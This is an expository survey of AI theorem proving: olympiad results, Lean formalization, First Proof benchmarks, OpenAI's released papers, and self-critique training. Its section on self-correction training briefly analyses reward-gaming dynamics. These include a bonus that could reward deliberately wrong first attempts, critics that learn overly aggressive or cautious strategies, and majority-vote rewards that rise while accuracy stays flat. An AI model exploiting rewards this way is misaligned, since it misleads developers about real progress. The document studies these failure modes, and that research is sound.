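Readers noticed that Google's and OpenAI's proofs differed in style, and style can make even a correct proof hard for a person to check. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes one reader who thought a Google proof was good but found OpenAI's proof of the same problem impenetrable. Another reader, Ernest Davis, compared OpenAI's proofs to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker, full of muttered reassurances.

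### How official was the grading?

In a statement that Willison reproduced, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said Google's system was the first AI to be officially graded at gold level. Some IMO coordinators, who mark the exam, were uneasy about how AI companies had sought marks. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to evaluate AI solutions on the spot. When marking students' work, coordinators use confidential marking schemes, hear from team leaders and consult each other to keep the marks consistent.

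The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points. But in a statement quoted by The Sizzle, an Australian newsletter, he said that the IMO could not verify the methods, how much computing was used, whether people were involved, or whether the results could be reproduced. The scores are probably sound, since both companies published their proofs and any mathematician can read them. The companies' own statements are the only evidence of the conditions under which the models produced the proofs.

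### Seven days on the easiest problem

Anyone can check the Lean proofs by running them through the kernel, so nobody had to trust a marker's judgment. But Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* pointed out that the questions had to be rewritten to suit the systems. ByteDance had people translate them by hand.

How hard a problem was to prove in Lean had little to do with how hard it was for people. The table compares Seed-Prover's times with difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, from Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). On this scale, 5 is very easy for an IMO problem and 50 is "brutal".

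| Problem | Chen's rating | Seed-Prover's time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, combinatorics | 5 | Three days, then four more after the deadline | 4,000 |
| 2, geometry | 20 | Two seconds, by a separate program | – |
| 3, number theory | 25 | Three days | 2,000 |
| 4, number theory | 15 | Three days | 4,000 |
| 5, algebra | 15 | Within a day | – |
| 6, combinatorics | 50 | Unsolved | – |

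Problem 1 asks about covering a triangular grid of points with lines. For a person, the main step is seeing that in any grid larger than the smallest, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller copy of the same problem. Google's and OpenAI's models needed paragraphs of algebra for this step, and Epoch AI attributes this to their poor spatial intuition. Seed-Prover found the right construction by the deadline but had no full proof, and the IMO gave it 2 points out of 7. It completed the proof after the deadline, and so solved the same five problems as the others.

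Harmonic's system uses ordinary language to look for a proof and Lean to check it. It writes an informal proof and breaks it into short lemmas, then translates the lemmas into Lean and corrects them using Lean's error messages. A tree search like AlphaProof's tries to prove each one. If the theorem is still unproved, the system marks which lemmas it proved, revises the list and starts again. Between rounds, Harmonic can retrain the model on its own attempts at the problem and the lemmas.

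The search network is a language model that reasons before each tactic and writes comments into the proof. It can read those comments at later steps, but its private reasoning is discarded before the next step. Early in training, the developers had to force the model to write comments. Later, the reward alone kept it writing them throughout its output, which suggests that informal notes help even when only a formal proof counts.

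### Generate, verify, refine

DeepSeekMath-V2 appeared four months after the 2025 IMO, with its training published. In the large search that Shao and colleagues used for contests, outlined earlier, one model does all the writing, checking and revising:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of a problem and analyses each of them 64 times.
2. The search takes the 64 proofs with the highest average marks and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults.
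3. The model writes one revised proof for each pair, which makes 512 new proofs for the pool.
4. The search repeats the last two steps until a proof passes all 64 checks, or for up to 16 rounds.

If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, a problem that runs to the search's limit takes about 8,000 proofs and half a million checks, so most of the computing goes to checking. The search depends on the model's ability to find faults in its own work, because a wrong proof that passes all 64 checks ends the search.

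Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proof of each problem.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% (35 of 42) |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% (118 of 120) |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. The model did not compete live, and the problems of all three contests were public before DeepSeek released it, so some solutions could have been in its training data.

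A similar loop can raise scores without any training. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built one from prompts alone. It solved five of the six 2025 problems with each of three existing models.

| Model | Score when picking the best of 32 solutions | Problems solved with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 |
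| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 |

The models could evidently do much more than their single answers suggested if something found the faults in their proofs and sent the proofs back for correction. When an early version of the result came out, Epoch AI cautioned that nobody had verified it independently.

### The Putnam in Lean

By the end of 2025, Lean systems no longer needed days for most contest problems. The startup Axiom entered its AxiomProver in that December's Putnam exam and received the problems from an official proctor as each part began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver proved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean within the exam time and the other four over the following days.

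Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists the time and tokens used for each proof. The first three problems each took 110 to 185 minutes and 6 to 8 million tokens. Those times are much shorter than the three days Seed-Prover spent on one number theory problem five months earlier, although the contests and systems differ. The proof of the third problem has 1,333 lines and 78 theorems.

### Perfect scores in 2026

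The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai with 666 contestants, seven of whom got a perfect score of 42. Within days, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) announced that their models, Celia and dots-note-3.0 respectively, had also scored 42. According to an AFP story in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies got the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. The story has no comparable account of the grading from Huawei.

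Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's model is the lightest of a family of three and that the company plans to release it openly. Neither story covers how the companies trained their models or how much computing they used.

Outside the contest, the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that each also scored the full 42 points. Leang and colleagues' Magenta pipeline, described earlier, proved all six problems in Lean. These results are unofficial, and the only source for Das's is a LinkedIn post.

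### NVIDIA's run, hour by hour

NVIDIA's Nemotron system was the most informative entry of 2026, though it didn't get full marks. Official IMO graders marked all six of its proofs and gave it 30 points, above the gold cutoff of 29. It worked in ordinary language, without tools or internet access. Moshkov and colleagues published the models, the code, the proofs and an account of the computing used.

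The system searches for proofs as DeepSeek's does, but with three models instead of one: the general Nemotron and the two specialists trained from it. In the first round, each model makes 16 attempts with each of eight sets of instructions, producing 384 proofs in total. One set asks for lemmas first, for example, and another asks for a search for counterexamples. Each specialist then judges every proof eight times, and a proof is accepted only if all 16 judgments give it full marks. Otherwise, the models use the critiques to revise up to 16 of the best proofs, making 192 new ones per round for up to eight rounds. When several proofs remain, all three models mark them from 0 to 7, and the system submits the one with the highest average.

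| Problem | Official points | GPU-hours until the submitted proof | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 613 | 1,246 |
| All | 30 | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The system found all four correct proofs, each within 76 minutes of the start of its session. It used about 4,800 GPU-hours in total, equivalent to running more than 500 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips through both sessions. Over two thirds of that computing time went to rounds that were already under way when a proof passed and to hours of further search on Problems 3 and 6, none of which changed the submission.

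The system's own verifiers and an outside jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both put the score at roughly 32. They gave the flawed proofs of Problems 3 and 6 about four points in total, while the official markers gave two.

This is a mistake about partial credit. No proof of Problem 3 or Problem 6 passed all 16 judgments, so the search on them continued until the deadline. All four proofs that passed earned full marks. On these six problems, the strict rule correctly separated complete proofs from incomplete ones, while the average marks were too high for the incomplete ones. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot, since judges from four companies made the same error. Six problems are too few to measure how often it happens.

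NVIDIA let the search continue after the deadline. About eight and a half hours in, it produced a better proof of Problem 6, using another 890 GPU-hours. Independent mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme, gave this proof 4 points out of 7. The verifiers were right not to accept it. The result for Problem 3 did not improve.

On 30 practice problems, most of the improvement came from the first round of revision. The outside jury gave the accepted proofs 91 out of 210 points before revision and 160 after one round of it. Later rounds added 7 more. Using a second model helped more than making extra attempts with one. The top-ranked proofs scored 139 points when the reinforcement-learning specialist made 256 first-round attempts per problem, and 159 when it made 128 and the other specialist made 64, using about the same number of tokens.

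### The same model in a different harness

A harness is the software that gives a model instructions and tools and controls what carries over from one session to the next. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) ran each of five models on the 2026 IMO problems, first in its developer's coding agent and then in their own harness, AutoFyn.

| Model | Developer's agent | AutoFyn |
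|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |

AutoFyn works in rounds, each starting a fresh session that carries over only what earlier rounds saved in files. Separate agents plan, write and review a proof, and the harness tries to refute it. AutoFyn checks algebra with a symbolic calculator, and if the proof claims a bound, it searches small and extreme cases for a counterexample. Finding none does not prove the bound. Hasan and colleagues think these checks are enough for olympiads, where the claims are concrete, but that research problems would need a proof assistant.

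The harness raised the three weaker models' scores by 6 to 11 points, enough to lift all of them over the gold cutoff. The reason is unclear from this test, because the harnesses also differed in running time, tools and access to information. The marks are also unofficial. Models audited the proofs, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. A proof missing any essential step got 0, which is harsher than the IMO's own rule. None of the weaker models' 18 runs solved Problem 3, one of the two problems NVIDIA's system failed to solve, so a harness evidently can't make up for all of a model's weaknesses.

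*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern. Its harness, which alternates between solving and review, raised Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 to full marks on the 2026 IMO and that year's physics and informatics olympiads. The harness also greatly narrowed the gap between open and closed models.

### How much can six problems show?

The IMO is a useful test because its problems are new each year, people have agreed standards for marking them, and hundreds of students provide a comparison. But six problems are a small sample, and their difficulty varies. Epoch AI argued that the 2025 gold-medal results revealed little about new abilities, because five of the problems had difficulty ratings of 25 or below and the last was far harder than anything an AI had solved. The contest therefore gave the language models no chance to match AlphaProof, which had proved a problem rated 40 the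 year before. They did show reliability, since each had one submission per problem and made no logical slip in five proofs. In 2026 several systems scored the full 42 points, so the contest could not rank them.

Differences in computing power also make the results hard to compare. NVIDIA used several hundred chips in the four and a half hours a student gets, and most companies have never disclosed how many they used. Terence Tao, a mathematician who attended the 2025 IMO, warned in remarks quoted by The Sizzle against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, when the companies choose their own test conditions. For the same reason, the results don't establish whether Lean or ordinary language works better. The language models were much faster in 2025, but nobody has published a comparison in which both approaches used the same base model and the same amount of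 computing power.

Contest problems also differ from most problems in mathematics. A committee has checked that each one is clearly stated and has a solution that a student can find in an afternoon. So an eighth round is worth trying after a system has failed seven, and even without a reference solution, grading can rely on the fact that a short proof exists. Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, as the mathematician Daniel Litt observed in a comment quoted by Willison (2025), while good research takes months or years.

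## Do the methods still work on research problems with no known answer?

An open problem has no reference solution or marking scheme, and model graders did much worse on olympiad proofs when they had neither. Research arguments are also longer. If each page had an independent 1% chance of containing a serious error, a 12-page proof would be sound 89% of the time and a 199-page proof only 14% of the time.

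Proof assistants handle long proofs well, but research often uses concepts that Mathlib does not define, and someone has to define them before Lean can check proofs that use them. Taylor describes how a colleague, David Muñoz-Lahoz, built a Lean library for Banach lattices, a topic in analysis. The core theory took him two months, with AI writing the code.

A research result should also be new, and Jiang and colleagues stress that a kernel check does not establish this. A model that appears to solve an open problem may have found the solution in an old paper.

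### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof, a nonprofit run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that arose in its contributors' research. The contributors have solved these problems but not published the solutions, so the systems cannot look up the answers, and referees can compare each system's proof with a human one.

The first batch of First Proof math problems, in February 2026, was an informal experiment with no official grading. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organizers found some AI solutions nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done alone. From the second batch on, they ran the systems themselves and recruited referees.

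The third batch, in October 2026, had ten problems with human proofs of at most 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then graded the anonymized solutions for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces the correctness scores, which are on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark.

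Declining to answer scored zero, so a wrong proof could score lower than no proof. If a correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof would raise the expected score only when it was more likely right than wrong. The scoring therefore rewards a system that can detect when its own proof is wrong.

| System | Models used | Problems passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 9 | $1,888 |
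| GPT-6 Astra, one query per problem | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | – |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

Siege, Anthropic's harness, declined five problems and passed three of the five it attempted. Every proof from Humanize had major errors, even though a harness of the same name had helped Kimi K3 get full marks on the 2026 IMO. A harness can fail to help a strong model. MerLean passed three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, even though First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Astra among MerLean's base models. With only ten problems, some of that difference could be luck.

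The referees were less impressed with the writing. They found adequate citations in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's responses got a negative average score for exposition.

### What the extra $1,852 bought

ProofCouncil, built mainly by researchers at ETH Zurich, searches for proofs by generating, checking and revising them, as the olympiad systems did. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that entered the second batch. An author model writes the proof and keeps a bibliography and a file of notes on failed ideas. A critic model reads all three and reports gaps, and the author revises. The author can also consult a council of three models from different companies, or ask a separate agent to run calculations in algebra software.

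The critic normally keeps a memory of earlier rounds, which helps it track progress but may also make it less critical of the argument. The system therefore replaces it every three rounds, and accepts a proof only if a critic with no memory of the discussion also passes it. On one second-batch problem, the critic with memory accepted seven different versions of the proof, but fresh critics rejected all seven. The human referees later judged the proof incomplete.

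This safeguard failed on another problem, where the critic passed a proof that relied on a technical claim its cited references did not support. Schmitt and colleagues later showed the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, which partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. It called for major revisions only after seeing the human solution, which would not exist for an open problem. On a third problem, the critic made the opposite mistake and rejected every version of a proof that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

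In the second batch, ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem and solved six of the nine problems for which it submitted a solution. A single GPT-5.5 Pro query cost about $12 and solved four of the same nine. In the third batch, the two extra problems that ProofCouncil passed cost about $926 each, compared with about $5 for each problem that Astra passed alone. Part of that gain may come from the other companies' models rather than from more computing.

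Schmitt and colleagues also tried 30 problems that researchers had sent them and that nobody had solved. The researchers reviewed 21 of the results.

| Researchers' verdict | Results |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Promising, not yet fully verified | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Correct solution to an easier version of the problem | 2 |

No reviewer found a false proof among the results that claimed to solve the stated problem. The two misreadings are harder to guard against than false proofs, because the critic tends to interpret the question the same way the author did. A mistranslated Lean statement is a similar problem, because Lean then checks a proof of the wrong statement.

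Google DeepMind's Aletheia uses a similar loop, in which a generator writes a solution in ordinary language, a verifier looks for faults, and a reviser repairs them. DeepMind claimed to have solved six of the ten problems in First Proof's first batch. *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, a hostile newsletter post, objects that such a loop breaks a rule allowing one attempt per question. That objection is weak, because the organizers did not enforce rules in the first batch, and in later batches they let ProofCouncil loop as long as nobody intervened. But Aletheia's six claimed solutions were not officially graded, so they cannot be compared directly with the third-batch scores.

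### Finding a proof in words, then checking it in Lean

The local smoothing conjecture, proposed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October 2026 and formalized it in Lean the next day. The result also settles two other central problems in analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It recruited outside experts as "shepherds" to organize groups of mathematicians who would work out what the proofs mean.

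OpenAI had followed the same order with ten earlier results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized each argument afterwards.

Formalizing an argument after it is finished requires formal definitions only for the ideas it uses. A system that searched in Lean from the start would need them for every idea it tried, including the ones that failed. Formalizing has also become much easier. Taylor recalls that in February 2026, getting an AI to formalize a paper was far from trivial and produced very poor code.

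Taylor uses Lean in a similar way during research. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six largely independent parts, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. Verifying a part as soon as it is finished lets Taylor's group take more risks with the next.

Formalization can also show that a proof is wrong. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) is partly a mathematician's account of a failed proof. A reviewer had advised formalizing the argument in Lean before submitting it anywhere, and doing so exposed a gap. The paper contrasts this with a proof from November 2026 that dozens of people rebuilt on their own machines within a day. Two Lean organizations certified both the statement and the proof, without journal refereeing.

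### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 6% of the problems attempted.

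The number of attempts is valuable because companies seldom disclose it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." Their own test uses 68 open questions, fixed in advance, from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models had to prove or disprove them in Lean for at most $300 each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four models solved none. Bloom chose the questions for their interest and difficulty, so the rate is a poor guide to performance on ordinary research questions. But the result shows that a model can pass most of First Proof's problems and still fail on nearly all of a harder set.

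The release also tested how well people can audit AI mathematics in bulk. Buzzard's Xena Project post says around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Other counts are lower, partly because not all the code is a complete proof. Leech and colleagues put the share with a full Lean certificate at 42%, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third.

About 38 of the 290 papers with code have code that does not state the main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that already impressive, but a reader who saw only that "the Lean code compiles" would greatly overestimate what had been checked. He suspects that OpenAI published before some formalizations were finished. A month after the release, nobody had systematically compared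 all the other formal statements with their papers, though he had no reason to expect them to fail that comparison.

OpenAI retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. Lean's kernel would catch a wrong sign in a proof, so the retractions are what one would expect if formal checking works. But three papers with the same kind of error are too few to estimate how much formal checking lowers the error rate. Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier work.

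Two of the results show how much the work of checking can vary. One is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so someone who reads Lean can check the statement in minutes. The other is a 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new papers from the same release, and an error in either could invalidate it.

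The mismatch between papers and code has continued. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers claim infinitely many.

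Outside the laboratories, the website Left to Solve lists 45,232 open problems and invites people to try solving them with their AI agents. By 1 December, news outlets were repeating its figure of 2,616 solved. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a blog post, notes that thousands of the machine-accepted submissions still need human judgment and that the site has already classified many as answering the wrong question.

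### Thirteen million lines for Fermat

Mathematicians have had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, so Anthropic's Lean version tested translation of a known proof at scale rather than discovery of a new one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude completed it largely autonomously in 11 days. According to the company's technical report, the Lean version contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of code, roughly 2.5 million of them generated boilerplate.

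A person reading one line of the code per second, eight hours a day, would need about 450 days to finish. Nobody has to read it all to trust the theorem, because answering Buzzard's four questions is enough. Reusing the intermediate theorems is harder, since most of the code is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

The project depended on both Claude and the platform its agents used, Prove2Me. This platform, from a Columbia University group, splits a large theorem into small tasks and records which results depend on which. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) says that earlier attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of these dependencies and repeated each other's work.

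Large formalizations were not always reliable. Quanta Magazine describes a May 2026 paper from Meta that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks but was full of errors, whereas experts accepted Anthropic's Fermat proof. By November, Anthropic could repeat that work in 30 hours. Large formalizations can also reveal errors in human mathematics. Axiom reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean.

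### Better training or more computing?

First Proof offers some evidence that the models themselves have improved. In the third batch, GPT-6 Astra passed two more problems than OpenAI's model had in the second, while the cost of the run fell from $117 to $36. Higher spending cannot explain the gain, although the problems were new and a dollar may have bought more computing by then. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of the 372 results came from a single agent with a single prompt. That also suggests that much of the model's ability does not depend on an elaborate harness. ProofCouncil's two extra problems and the failed early attempts at Fermat show that the work done after training still matters.

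OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives the closest view of training. In February, the company tried First Proof's first batch of ten problems on a model still being trained to think more rigorously. The model could already solve two of them, and by OpenAI's own estimate, it solved at least three more as training continued.

This was not a controlled experiment. The researchers sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. They at first believed a sixth proof, of Problem 2, was probably correct, but later concluded it was wrong.

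Even if training caused the improvement, the account does not identify the reward used. The same is true of the October release. OpenAI included ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted, but did not say whether Lean, a learned verifier or something else scored the model's proofs during training.

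## Can a model improve by judging itself with no outside check?

The graders described so far learned what counts as correct partly from outside sources such as experts' marks, answer keys or Lean. Without such a source, a model has only its own output to learn from. In the strictest sense, "self-critique" means training in which the model's own verdicts are the only reward. People also use the term for the easier cases of asking a model to review and revise its answer, or training it to criticise solutions whose final answers the developers already know.

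### Asking a model to check its answer

In 2023, asking models to review their own answers usually made the answers worse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by having them answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. It compared this with a version that consulted an answer key and stopped as soon as the answer was right. The questions included school maths problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions about everyday life from CommonSenseQA.

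| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it changed wrong answers to right ones. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used an answer key so that the model reviewed only its wrong answers. This prevented it from changing right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, the key also helps because a request to try again reveals that the last choice was wrong.

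Huang and colleagues found simpler explanations for two other apparent successes. In a writing task, the review instructions had described the requirements more fully than the original instructions. With better instructions from the start, first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1. In the other case, copies of one model debated by criticising each other's answers. Three copies debating for two rounds produced nine responses and scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

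### Training a model to revise

A year later, Google DeepMind trained a model to correct its own answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Flash had the same weakness before this training. Its accuracy on MATH problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because it corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

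Training the model to imitate successful revisions barely helped, because it mostly learned to leave its answers unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts had a similar result. The model can earn full reward by correcting its mistakes or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, and the training problems do not favour either strategy.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages. It first trains the second attempt while holding the first close to the original model's behaviour, which stops the two from becoming copies of each other. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus on the second:

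bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The table uses α = 2 and leaves out the penalty for drifting from the original model.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | −1 |

The policy now loses reward when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. However, it earns more for a wrong first answer followed by a right one than for two right answers, which could encourage wrong first attempts. There is no sign that this happened on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. Second-attempt accuracy was 64.4% with the bonus and 62.6% without it. The full method corrected wrong answers on 5.8% of the problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on only 1.4%.

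SCoRe needs no answer key after training, but it checks every attempt against one during training. The model therefore uses outside information to learn when to revise its answers.

Reasoning models now do much of this self-checking within a single answer. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, note that DeepSeek-R1 began to interrupt its solutions with remarks such as "wait", although its training rewarded only final answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark of correction methods, finds that these methods can improve accuracy. The 2023 result is clearly out of date for strong models on olympiad problems, where a loop of checking and revising greatly raised scores without further training. Reconsidering still adds little in some settings, such as when o3 grades proofs.

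### Critics that learn from known answers

A critic is a model that reads a solution and comments on it. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one model answers a question, the critic comments, and the first model revises its answer. Training changes only the critic. A critic rewarded when the revised answer was right became too cautious. It encouraged the first model to keep its answers, so that model kept its right answers but also most of its wrong ones.

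Xi and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right and 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. A critic could then spoil four right answers for every wrong one it fixed and still get more reward than if it had changed nothing, so it became too aggressive. With either reward, the critic got better at recognising right answers or wrong ones, but worse at recognising the other kind.

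To address this, Xi and colleagues trained the critic to judge answers before training it to give advice on improving them. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward of 1 when its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key. The second stage keeps this reward and adds another when the revised answer is correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report a gain of about 9 points on the kinds of task used in training and about 6 on others.

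Stepwise Think-Critique trains one small model to solve problems and judge each step of its solution as it goes. The model first imitates 5,056 examples with critiques written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewards a correct final answer and, separately, a final verdict that agrees with the answer key. The verdict reward adjusts only the critiques, so it does not directly change how the model solves problems. Verdicts on earlier steps improve only indirectly, just as earlier solution steps do when only the final answer is rewarded.

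| Training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.8% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without the verdict reward | 95.7% | 21.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with the verdict reward | 89.8% | 42.6% |

The verdict reward doubled the share of wrong answers that the model caught, though it still missed more than half. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 41.2% to 48.4%. The trained model scored 48.5% with the critiques switched off, so writing them did not make it more accurate. The improvement came from training, which also used the ordinary final-answer reward.

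Critiques can help train a model even without reinforcement learning. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reproduce GPT-4o's critiques of 50,000 answers, nearly half of which GPT-4o judged wrong. The model averaged 57.1% on six maths tests, compared with 50.4% when trained to reproduce GPT-4o's own solutions instead. The outside knowledge here came from a stronger model, whereas in DeepSeek's reward for honest self-analysis it came from the experts whose marks were used to train the verifier.

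### Rewarding the most common answer

The simplest substitute for an answer key is a vote. The policy attempts a problem several times, and a program treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of all the others. If training ran to its optimum in each round, the majority answer would gain by a fixed factor:

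new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to its previous version. Suppose the factor is 2 and the model faces two problems, each with two plausible answers. The model gives 60% probability to the right answer on problem A and to a wrong answer on problem B.

| Round | A, chance of the right answer | B, chance of the right answer | Average accuracy | Average reward |
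|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 50% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 50% | 0.96 |

Training makes the model more likely to give whichever answer is already most common. The reward climbs towards 1 while accuracy stays at 50%, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. A real update moves the model only part of the way towards the majority answer in each round. He and colleagues prove that the model ends up giving only the answer that had the majority at the start, provided that the majority never changes and every update strengthens it.

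By round 4, the right answer to problem B is so rare that about half of all groups of 16 attempts would not contain it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this kind of failure. *Dual Consensus* (2026) aims to avoid it by adding a second, more exploratory set of attempts that also count as votes.

Accuracy rises if the right answer is the most common one on most problems. With seven problems like A and three like B, it would go from 54% to 70%. But the original model would also have scored 70% by voting over many attempts at each problem. Training has made a single attempt as accurate as that vote, which saves a lot of test-time compute, though the model still fails on the same three problems.

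Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, credits a theoretical paper by a different Huang and colleagues with the general idea that self-improvement is sharpening, a shift of probability towards responses that are already likely under the model. Sharpening helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right. That is a less safe assumption on hard problems. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that correct answers to complex problems are often not the most frequent ones.

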